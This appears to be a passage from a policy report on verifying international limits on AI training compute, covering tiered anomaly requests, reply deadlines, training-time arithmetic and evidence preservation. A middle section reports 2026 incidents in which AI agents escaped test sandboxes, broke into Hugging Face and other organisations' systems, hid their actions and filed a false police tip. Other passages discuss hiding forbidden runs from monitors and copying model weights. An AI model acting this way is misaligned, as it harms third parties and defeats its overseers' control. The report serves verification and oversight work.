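Unlike the other anomalies, loss of monitoring is not evidence that the chips were misused. It still warrants a formal request because each day without readings at a 10,000-chip cluster adds 240,000 chip-hours that the verifier may never be able to check. The IAEA similarly counts a refusal of access as a possible anomaly without first determining whether any material is missing. For requests in this tier, the verifier should ask the state to restore the readings at once and explain the failure afterwards, since a technician can often replace a meter long before anyone knows why it broke.

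Each tier should have its own deadline, mainly because delay is much more harmful for some anomalies than for others. A forbidden training run can finish in weeks, whereas a wrong delivery total will do no more harm next month than it does today. A single deadline would either force operators to rush through trivial corrections or be too slow for a live run. Separate tiers would also let a government ask about a small error without appearing to make an accusation. Regulators already use graded responses. *Setting NRC Alarm Thresholds Inventory Differences and Process Unit Loss* (1995) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires uranium fuel plants to take escalating action when losses reach set alarm levels.

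Critics can reply that tiers would add a new dispute to every case. The requesting state would want the tier with the shortest deadline, the requested state would insist the matter was clerical, and they might spend days arguing over the tier before anyone looked at a log. The parties also often cannot know whether missing hours are a clerical matter or a training run, and so which tier applies, until they have the explanation the request is meant to obtain. With a single deadline, they would only have to check whether the reply arrived on time.

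This is a serious objection, but careful drafting can answer most of it. The agreement should define each tier by what the monitors observed, not what they suspect. Monitors can establish as fact that a meter has stopped reporting or that a balance is more than three standard errors short. The border between unexplained compute and signs of training is less clear, so the agreement could set a numerical cutoff there. For example, a gap could move automatically into the higher tier if it is large enough for a tenth of the training threshold. For a 10²⁵ limit, that is about 280,000 H100 chip-hours at full speed.

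The requesting state should also be able to choose the tier provisionally, so that the deadline runs while the two sides argue about it. If the tier proves too severe, the requested state will have had to hurry, but the case can be moved down. Waiting for agreement could use up the time the short deadline was meant to save. New evidence that moves a case up should shorten the time remaining and never restart the clock. To discourage states from calling everything urgent, the agreement could limit how many requests each may place in the top tiers per year, as some treaties do for challenge inspections.

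The four tiers may need only two deadlines for formal requests. Signs of training and loss of monitoring could share the faster one, and unexplained compute could have the slower one. Clerical mismatches could stay with the technical secretariat unless the operator failed to correct them. There would then be only one boundary to argue over, and the size of the gap would usually determine which side of it a case fell on.

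## How much training fits inside the waiting period?

The deadline needed depends on how soon the cluster could finish a forbidden training run. In the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a reply, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times a training threshold of 10²⁵. A cluster of 1,000 would reach about 3 per cent of that threshold in the same time.

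### The timing rule

The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is

time to threshold = remaining FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilisation).

The remaining FLOP are the threshold minus what the run has already used. At 990 trillion operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP a day. The table applies this rate to runs that start from zero FLOP and use the whole cluster.

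| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

To stop a run before it crosses the threshold, the parties need

detection + reply + judgment + stopping < time to threshold.

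Detection lasts from the start of the run until someone notices the anomaly. The state then replies, someone assesses the reply, and the operator stops the run if the explanation is inadequate. These last three steps must fit into the time left after detection.

A ten-day wait for a reply is about half a per cent of the time that 16 chips need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the time that 1,000 chips need, and 34 times what 100,000 chips need, so no single deadline can suit all three. The 16-chip case comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Diplomats could exchange letters about such a small cluster for months before it got far towards that limit.

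The results also depend on the assumed utilisation. At 60 per cent, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days instead of 29. Negotiators should therefore assume a high utilisation when they set deadlines, because if they guess too low, a forbidden run can finish before the reply arrives. Guessing too high means an honest state has to reply more quickly than necessary.

### Time lost before and after the reply

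Monitors with good instruments can detect hidden training within seconds. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check based on the electric current a chip draws. During a test day with 192 bursts of hidden training, the alarm came a median of three seconds after a burst began. The check relied on a complete set of reference recordings of the declared work, and the timed trial covered only training that alternated with that work, not training that ran alongside it.

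Compute accounting is much slower. If a verifier balances the accounts once a month, a run that starts on the first day on a 10,000-chip cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29, before the verifier can see a shortfall. A short reply deadline would not help. The verifier would have to balance the accounts more often, perhaps weekly, or add an instrument that gives an earlier warning.

Stopping a declared cluster is physically simple. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Getting someone to give the order may take longer, especially if the company goes to court.

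Suppose a 100,000-chip cluster starts a training run that will reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 70 hours. If detection takes one hour, judgment a day and stopping six hours, the state must reply within 39 hours for the run to be stopped before it finishes. If the state had ten days to reply, the run would finish a week before the deadline, even if the other steps took no time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar condition to whole countries, using an economic model in which two rivals pause AI development and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A rule that allowed ten months for detection would work at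 first but be too slow a year later. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed growth rates, but any treaty that sets a fixed number of days has the same weakness if its members keep adding chips.

Gan's model is also a reason not to treat the timing rule as absolute. A moderate risk of discovery might deter a state from cheating, and in the baseline case a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough, though this result depends on assumed values for what each country stands to gain or lose. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that consider even one forbidden model intolerable would want a procedure fast enough to stop the run, while those content to make cheating unattractive could accept a slower one.

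### How large clusters are and how long runs last

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. It finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when the largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the capacity of the Memphis site of that name at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. A training run using the whole site at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six hours.

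Such a site usually runs several jobs at once. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that users may divide a data centre between them or run many jobs in parallel. A verifier setting a deadline should still assume that the operator could use the whole site for one job, because the deadline has to work in the worst case.

Some sites outside the United States are also near the 100,000-chip row of the table. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028. The time it needs to perform 10²⁵ FLOP would then fall from 3.6 days to about 2.1. These estimates rely partly on satellite images, and Epoch AI expects its figures for a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. A deadline should therefore use the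 declared chip count, which inspectors can check.

Epoch AI also rates chips by their speed in an 8-bit number format (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these less precise operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Under the counting rule in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, each 8-bit operation would count in full. So an 8-bit training run could reach a threshold in about half the time shown in the table, if it achieved the same utilisation.

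Epoch AI estimates from a set of 38 large language models that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and still finish ahead. On the current trend, training times would reach that limit around May 2027, with estimates ranging from August 2025 to September 2029.

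But inspectors can't count on having nine months. Developers train for months because they want the best model their chips can produce, whereas a cheat may only need to pass the threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of that size would take 73 days on 200,000 H100-equivalents and 13 days on the whole of Colossus 2.

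Later stages of training, which may teach a model to reason better or use software tools, can be much shorter than the main run. If such a stage needed 2 per cent as much compute as a main run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would use 10²⁴ FLOP and take seven hours on 100,000 chips. Some developers now use far more compute than that on later stages, so no single percentage fits every model.

The time needed to reach a threshold also depends on whether the agreement counts earlier training. A state may already own a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the agreement adds further training to that total, only 10²⁴ FLOP remain before a threshold of 10²⁵, and 10,000 chips can do that much training in three days instead of 29. If the agreement ignores earlier training, the chips need the full 29 days to reach the threshold, but the state could produce a model well above the intended limit without breaking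 the rule.

Much of the preparation can happen before the waiting period begins. Epoch AI describes the final run as the last step in a long process of testing ideas at smaller scales and generating training data. A state could do much of this work in permitted experiments and hide only the final run. Inspectors would then see months of ordinary research, and the forbidden training would take only a few days.

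The time available will also shrink if technology keeps improving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If an agreement lowered its threshold to match, and the largest site's computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, the time that site needed to reach the threshold would fall about tenfold a year. Limits on new chips or on research into algorithms would slow this decline, which is one reason Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training.

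Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* suggests an even shorter time. It criticises Plan A, a proposal for a long pause agreed between the United States and China. It argues that during such a pause, companies would accumulate chips and discover powerful algorithms they were not allowed to use, and that a secret project combining the two could reach superintelligence "within a week". This forecast assumes that AI systems would rapidly improve their own software in the 2030s, which is much more speculative than the arithmetic of a training run. If the forecast is right, a reply after ten days would come too late even if the threshold was still weeks away.

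### Why late discovery may not undo the result

Inspectors who discover a chemical stockpile late can still have it destroyed, and replacing it would take as much work as making it did, but a finished model is a set of files that can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. A connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it to another building in about 27 minutes. The state could then delete the original in front of inspectors and keep the copy. To be sure no copy survived, inspectors would have to search everywhere a disk could be, which no treaty is likely to allow.

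Stopping the run just short of the threshold only partly solves the problem. A model with 90 per cent of its planned training may be nearly as capable as the finished one, and another cluster can resume training from its latest saved copy. The parties would therefore need to stop a suspicious run well before the threshold and secure its saved copies.

Deleting the files would also leave the engineers' knowledge intact. Epoch AI argues that a competitor who learns which methods worked can reproduce a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost, because most of the spending goes to exploration. The team that trained a forbidden model could reproduce it even more easily.

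Scher, Abecassis and colleagues conclude that an agreement should take effect before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more intrusive. They acknowledge that existing chips may leave too little time to stop a state that breaks out of the agreement. If states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on strong verification and enforcement.

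Late discovery could still prevent much of the harm, because a finished model does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, and using it widely takes a lot of compute. Baker and colleagues treat mass deployment, like frontier training, as something that occupies thousands of chips for months and that verifiers could therefore oversee.

The strength of this argument depends on how many copies the owner needs to run. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At 40 per cent utilisation, a model with a trillion weights would produce about 200 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. Serving a million people at once, at 30 tokens a second each, would take about 150,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. Sixteen chips could support about a hundred simultaneous conversations at that speed. Models that use only some of their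 weights for each token need fewer chips, but real services often run below 40 per cent utilisation, so they need more.

A hundred copies would be far too few to transform an economy or equip an army, but they might be enough to help a small team find weaknesses in computer systems or design a pathogen. Controlling large clusters therefore protects well against mass use of a forbidden model, but much less well against a theft or a secret project that needs only a few copies.

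### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

The IAEA faces a similar timing problem with diverted nuclear material, and it sets its inspection intervals by how close the material is to a weapon. It starts from the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The table lists the IAEA's estimates of conversion time beside the timeliness goals from its 2001 glossary, which are its targets for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

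| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the factories, tested its methods with substitute materials and assembled the other parts of the bomb. An AI agreement should similarly assume that the operator has the code and data ready and can use the whole cluster at once, because a verifier who waited for proof of such preparations would usually act too late.

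The two columns match only loosely. According to the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but a state with plutonium metal could make bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month goal required detection. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which would take up some of that gap. The goals also cover only detection, leaving no time for questions, a decision or a response. An AI agreement that copied them would repeat that omission, which would be harder to justify because a late response to a finished training run may achieve little.

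The IAEA may accept longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. In an AI agreement, a state's good record would not reduce how much training its chips could do before a deadline. Equipment that detects a forbidden run within minutes would be a better reason for a longer deadline, because it leaves more of the available time for the reply.

### A deadline scaled to the cluster

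Negotiators could follow the nuclear example and tie the deadline to the size of the cluster and the compute remaining before the threshold. For example, after an alarm, the requested state might have to reply within half the time the cluster would need to reach the threshold, or within ten days if that is sooner. The rest of the time would be left for judging the case and stopping the training. The table shows the results of this rule for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

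| H100-equivalents | Reply deadline if the run has just begun | Reply deadline if it may be halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 7.3 days |
| 100,000 | 35 hours | 18 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |

At the start of a run, the ten-day limit would still apply to clusters of up to about 14,600 H100-equivalents. The threshold affects the deadline as much as the size of the cluster does. At the Inner Mongolian site, the deadline would be about four hours for a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, 43 hours for 10²⁵, and the ten-day maximum for 10²⁶.

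A deadline set by a formula shortens automatically when an operator adds chips, whereas a fixed list of deadlines would have to be renegotiated. A formula also gives operators a reason to keep good records, because a cluster with few unexplained chip-hours gets more time to answer.

That headroom is harder to calculate than it looks from the table, because nobody outside a secret run knows how far it has got. The verifier would have to assume that all the unexplained chip-hours went into it. At a 10,000-chip cluster, 250,000 unexplained chip-hours would amount to about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, leaving 28 days before the run reached a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the logs had been missing for a whole month, the run might already be complete, and the formula would give a deadline of zero. The agreement would need a minimum reply time for such cases, even though the reply could no longer prevent the run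 from crossing the threshold.

States could also try to get longer deadlines by dividing their chips among several sites. Ten sites of 10,000 chips would each have ten days to reply, although together they could reach the threshold in three days. The formula should use the combined capacity of all the sites that could share a training run, including sites owned by different companies if fast cables connect them. Verifying those connections would take additional work, and states would probably argue about which sites to group together.

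The rule works least well at the largest sites. A reply deadline of 3.5 hours could expire while the engineer who understood the anomaly was asleep, and a run already halfway along would leave less than two hours after the deadline to reach a judgment and shut the run down. A shorter deadline would be missed more often and wouldn't improve the answers. At sites this large, the parties can gain time for a proper explanation only if the disputed work pauses while they wait.

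## How quickly can an honest operator answer?

If honest states often missed a deadline, a late reply would be weak evidence of cheating. The other parties would have to ignore late replies or punish states that had done nothing wrong. Negotiators therefore need to know how quickly a well-run operator can find out what happened and report it before they set a deadline.

Nobody has measured how quickly an honest operator can answer questions about its compute records. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when AI companies had to reconstruct what their own systems had done.

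### The steps between request and reply

Suppose a ministry receives a request about 250,000 unexplained chip-hours at a company's cluster. An official has to contact the company, and its engineers have to find the logs and work out what ran. The company and the ministry then remove secrets from the reply, and a senior official approves it. The table gives rough estimates for a case with an innocent cause, which are illustrative and not measured.

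| Step | Prepared state and operator | Unprepared state and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry receives the request and finds the right official | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Ministry reaches the company and any customer renting the chips | 2 hours | 3 days |
| Engineers find the logs | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Engineers reconstruct the workload | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Company and ministry remove secrets | 12 hours | 5 days |
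| Senior official approves and sends the reply | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Total | 45 hours | 21 days |

Most of the early steps are quick if someone has planned for them. A duty officer can phone a named engineer at night, but a request sent to a general mailbox on a Friday may wait until Monday. Reconstructing what happened takes longer even with good preparation, because engineers may have to compare several logs to explain a job that failed and restarted. Clearing secret information for release could take days if the company, its customer and an intelligence service disagree about what to reveal.

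On these estimates, ten days is more than enough for the prepared operator but less than half of what the unprepared one needs. However, the formula in the previous section allows only 35 hours for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so even the prepared operator would give a full answer ten hours late.

### How long AI companies took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, could attack computer systems. Some agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. The alarm that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, according to its technical report. Staff found the link to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July.

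Staff found the link quickly, partly because Hugging Face had evidence to compare. OpenAI recovered some stolen login credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after discovering the break-in. A requesting state could likewise speed up a reply by giving the exact cluster, hours and readings that prompted its question. If it withholds these to protect a source, it should allow more time.

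Before 20 July, OpenAI could have answered honestly and still been wrong. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether the break-in had affected its own data. Some of its staff had known part of the story since 27 June, when they traced an alarm to agents using a software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' activity. A ministry that asked only a company's managers could likewise pass on a false answer in good faith.

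A fuller account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), did not appear until 26 August, 38 days after the alarm. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They first worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and a broader search later produced 1,196. They used AI tools for much of the analysis. METR found these tools often unreliable, but thought a similar investigation would have been impossible in the available time without them.

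OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, when it was still trying to reach one of them.

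That account was incomplete, and its explanation was partly wrong. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first search had missed. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but in September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the earlier analysis. By then it had scanned about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity.

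The third case was much simpler, but Anthropic discovered it much later. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found it in test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

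| Incident | Event | Detection | First account | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI alarm on 19 July; link found on 20 July | 21 July | METR's report on 26 August |
| Claude models' break-ins during tests | One in January; three others from April onwards | Three by 24 July; the fourth in August | 30 July | September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to the police | 9 October |

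The time from detection to explanation matters most for a treaty deadline, because the requesting state has already detected the anomaly. In the first two cases, staff established the basic facts within about two days of starting to look and published them within about a week, but a reliable explanation took more than a month. In the police tip case, detection took 72 days and reporting to the police took another nine, although the case involved only one web form.

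These investigations examined model behaviour rather than compute records, so the comparison is loose. METR had to study why agents joined an attack and whether they had hidden their actions. An operator explaining missing chip-hours mainly has to show which job used which chips and when, which should be easier if the logs are intact. But the companies could decide what to publish, did not have to satisfy a rival government, and had skilled engineers, whom a smaller operator might lack. Two days therefore looks like a reasonable target for establishing basic facts, but it is not a proven lower limit for compute records.

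### What domestic reporting deadlines allow

Several governments already set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and a separate voluntary EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred (2025 bill) |
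| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the company becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | For the first report, when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |

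The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred, which could be much later than when it first has reason to believe one did. At OpenAI, a 72-hour deadline counted from the alarm on 27 June would have expired on 30 June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the count had started when staff found the link on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after the company's public account.

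All these clocks depend on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its systems poorly may never start one. The 72 days in which nobody noticed the police tip would not have counted. Anthropic told the police nine days after the discovery, which is longer than New York's limit and shorter than California's, although the incident was probably too minor for either law to apply. A treaty could avoid disputes about knowledge by starting the clock when the requested state's contact point receives the request. An automatic receipt would record the time, and the clock would keep running over weekends.

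These deadlines are also mostly for notification. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, which is much less than a treaty partner would need to resolve an anomaly. Some reporting duties also lack clear penalties. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, describes a White House requirement, announced in October 2026 without specified penalties, to disclose and fix AI security incidents.

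The EU rules are the most useful model for a treaty because they separate an early report from a complete one. Article 73 lets companies submit an incomplete first report if they need to in order to meet the deadline. But the code's final deadline starts only once the incident is resolved, so a long investigation can keep postponing it. An agreement between rivals would need a final date that does not depend on the requested state declaring the matter closed.

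### A reply in three stages

METR recommends a similar approach to AI incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower first one could provide basic facts sooner. Under a compute agreement, a state could reply in three stages.

In an **acknowledgement**, the state would confirm that it had received the request, name a contact and state whether the operator had been told to keep its records. It should also state whether the disputed work was still running. Four hours should be enough with a duty officer and a company contact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would allow 36 hours. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could get halfway to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

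A **preliminary account** would state which jobs were logged for the disputed hours, how many chip-hours remain unexplained and what the operator is still checking. It would be due by the formula's deadline, at most ten days after the request. On the estimates above, a prepared operator could reach the logs in seven hours. If the parties had agreed in advance which facts a state could release, the reply could be sent within about 12 hours.

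A **full account** would explain the cause and supply the supporting records. It could be due 10 days after the deadline for the preliminary account. The state would then have 20 days in total at a small cluster, almost as long as the unprepared operator needs, and about 11.5 days at a cluster of 100,000.

States can shorten the deadline to no less than 12 hours, because an operator needs that long to prepare a preliminary account. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula gives any cluster above about 290,000 H100-equivalents less than 12 hours, even if the suspected run has just begun. The pause suggested for the largest sites would therefore have to cover all clusters above about that size.

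### When to allow more time

Some honest operators will still need longer, for example if a log is damaged or a customer abroad is slow to respond. The agreement could allow one extension of fixed length, perhaps ten days, for the full account. The state would have to request the extension before the deadline and say exactly what was missing, who was looking for it and when it expected an answer. It would still have to submit everything it had found so far.

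METR's visits to OpenAI show that extra time can help when it has a specific purpose. On the second visit, the investigators ran more experiments and clarified how OpenAI had selected the records. On the third, they received a wider set of records to fill gaps they had identified. If a state asked for ten more days only because the matter was complicated, the other parties could not tell whether the time had helped.

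An extension should be available only if the disputed work has stopped or monitors can see that it is not the training they suspect. Otherwise a suspicious run could finish in the extra time. States should not be able to extend the deadline for the acknowledgement. They should be able to extend the deadline for the preliminary account only for a reason outside their control, such as a power cut at the company's offices. A second extension for the full account should require the consent of the requesting state or whichever body judges the case.

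### What an operator can prepare in advance

An operator can prepare much of its answer before any request arrives. For each large job, it could keep a one-page summary of the chips used, the start and finish times, the customer, the estimated FLOP and the location of the detailed logs. Engineers would update the page when a job failed or moved to other chips. The operator could then answer the first questions by looking up the summary by cluster and date.

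Missing details of this kind hampered the 2026 investigations. The records METR received had approximate start and finish times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR it could not reconstruct those times within the available time and computing budget, so METR had to estimate them. Anthropic missed its fourth incident because its first search covered only test runs that it believed could have had internet access. A complete index of where records are kept would have made this omission less likely.

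States could also agree on a standard reply form and decide which fields their companies may always release. Otherwise, they may spend the deadline arguing about secrecy. METR and OpenAI had to negotiate what to publish even though they were cooperating. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the two had to agree on how to describe redactions. A chip count and a finish time should be easier to clear for release than a model's reasoning, although a military customer might object to revealing even those.

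Drills would show whether the deadlines were realistic. The technical secretariat could send each state an unannounced test request about an ordinary job every few months and record how long each step took. If well-prepared operators regularly needed 20 hours for a preliminary account, negotiators could raise the 12-hour minimum before a real case made it politically sensitive.

### Would short deadlines produce empty replies?

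A government under pressure may send a few vague sentences to meet the deadline. It may also commit to an explanation before engineers have checked it, then feel obliged to defend it. Anthropic's July account shows that even a company that discloses voluntarily can give a wrong explanation when it works quickly. A longer deadline might have produced a better first account.

But waiting for a complete account would have delayed useful action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company had finished assessing whether the attack affected customers' data. Because of this notice, OpenAI already knew about the break-in when it found the stolen credentials four days later. Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI's preliminary account and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day. These early accounts were useful because they contained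 specific facts, even though the explanations were unfinished.

The agreement could therefore require specific facts in the preliminary account and leave the explanation for later. A reply that omitted the list of jobs or the number of unexplained chip-hours would not meet the deadline. The state could write "unknown" for an item, but it would have to say why and when it expected to know. Checking whether the reply is complete takes minutes and does not require judging whether the answers are true.

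States also need to be able to correct an early reply without an automatic penalty, or their lawyers will remove anything that might turn out to be wrong. Allowing corrections gives a dishonest state some room to submit a false account and revise it when challenged, but keeping every version, with the date and reason for each change, would make that harder. Revising the number of unexplained chip-hours after engineers find another log is an ordinary correction. The other parties should be much more suspicious of a correction if the state first reported that a cluster was idle while its own meter showed it running at full power.

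## What evidence can disappear, and how can it be preserved?

The other parties can test a reply only against records that still exist. Under the three-stage reply, a state with a small cluster could have 20 days to give a full account, and routine data deletion could erase much of the evidence in that time. The agreement therefore needs a preservation duty, which requires the operator to keep records, logs and model files unchanged once it receives notice of an anomaly.

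### How long each kind of evidence lasts

Operators choose most retention periods themselves, so the lifetimes in the table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | What data entered or left the cluster | Less than a second, unless a device records it |
| Working memory of chips | What a job is doing now | Until the job ends or the power fails |
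| Saved model versions | How far training had got | Hours for intermediate versions, years for finished models |
| Job schedules and logs | Which job used which chips, and when | Days to months |
| Power records | When the chips were busy | Days for detailed readings, years for billing totals |
| Physical hardware | Which chips were present and how cables linked them | Years, but faulty parts may leave within days |
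| Staff testimony | What a job was for and who ordered it | Years, with fading detail |

Few rules set a minimum time for keeping records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but these logs cover how a system behaves in use, not which chips trained it. The 2026 investigations give some idea of what survives in practice. Anthropic could still find an incident from months earlier in its records, but OpenAI's records lacked times for individual actions.

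Most evidence is lost through routine operations. Saved versions of a large model take up so much space that engineers often set training software to delete old versions as it writes new ones. Logging systems overwrite their oldest entries when storage fills up. Hardware failures clear working memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, based on figures from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would have about 48 failures during a ten-day wait for a reply, and technicians would normally replace the faulty parts and restart the jobs.

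Staff may remember a job's purpose long after the logs are gone, but probably not its exact hours. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple to arrange but uncertain in effect, because accomplices may lie without being caught. Written statements taken from the staff on duty in the first few days would give interviewers something to compare with later answers.

### One deadline for keeping records, another for explaining them

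An agreement should give operators hours to secure their records and give states days to explain the anomaly. An engineer can switch off automatic deletion without knowing what caused the anomaly, but reaching a reliable explanation took more than a month in two of the 2026 cases. Operators can prevent most digital losses with a few commands, whereas inspectors looking for signs of a nuclear test cannot stop radioactive traces from decaying.

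The operator's duty to preserve evidence should start when the notice arrives, and the state should confirm in its four-hour acknowledgement that the operator has complied. The notice could go to the operator's on-call engineer and the ministry at the same time, because even in a well-prepared state, a request that passes through the ministry might take three hours to reach the company. The law that lets the ministry demand a company's records should also make these notices binding.

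Criminal investigators already treat preserving data and getting access to it as separate steps. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) lets one state ask another to preserve computer data quickly. The second state must then keep the data for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting state time to submit a formal request to see it.

Preserving evidence costs little and reveals nothing, so even an alarm too weak to justify a formal request could trigger a preservation notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters with about one false alarm a day, each cluster would receive an unnecessary notice about once every three years. That is a small burden compared with losing the logs when an alarm is real.

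A notice alerts a state that has something to hide, as a clarification request would, and no legal duty can physically prevent the deliberate destruction of evidence. But after a notice, the operator can no longer describe a deletion as routine. Records made before the notice and held by someone else would help to expose the deletion.

### What a preservation notice should specify

A vague order to "keep all relevant records" would leave an honest operator guessing and give a dishonest one room to argue. The notice should specify:

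- the clusters concerned, including linked sites that could have shared the job
- the disputed hours, with a margin of perhaps a week on either side
- the records to keep, such as job queues, logs, settings files, saved models and power readings
- any failed chips and disks that technicians must store instead of returning to the manufacturer
- the person at the company who is responsible for keeping everything
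- the deadline for confirming compliance and the date on which the duty ends.

An end date for preservation matters because storage costs money and some records may contain customers' private data. A renewable 90-day period would cover the 30 days that a full account could take with an extension, and leave two months to assess it.

If a job is still running, the operator should be told to save a complete copy before cutting the power, because losing power clears the chips' memory. The copy should include the values needed to resume training. For a model with a trillion weights, it should fit on a 28-terabyte hard drive, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate costs about €500. The operator would have to encrypt the copy immediately, since it might itself be a forbidden model.

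### Should losing the records count as a violation?

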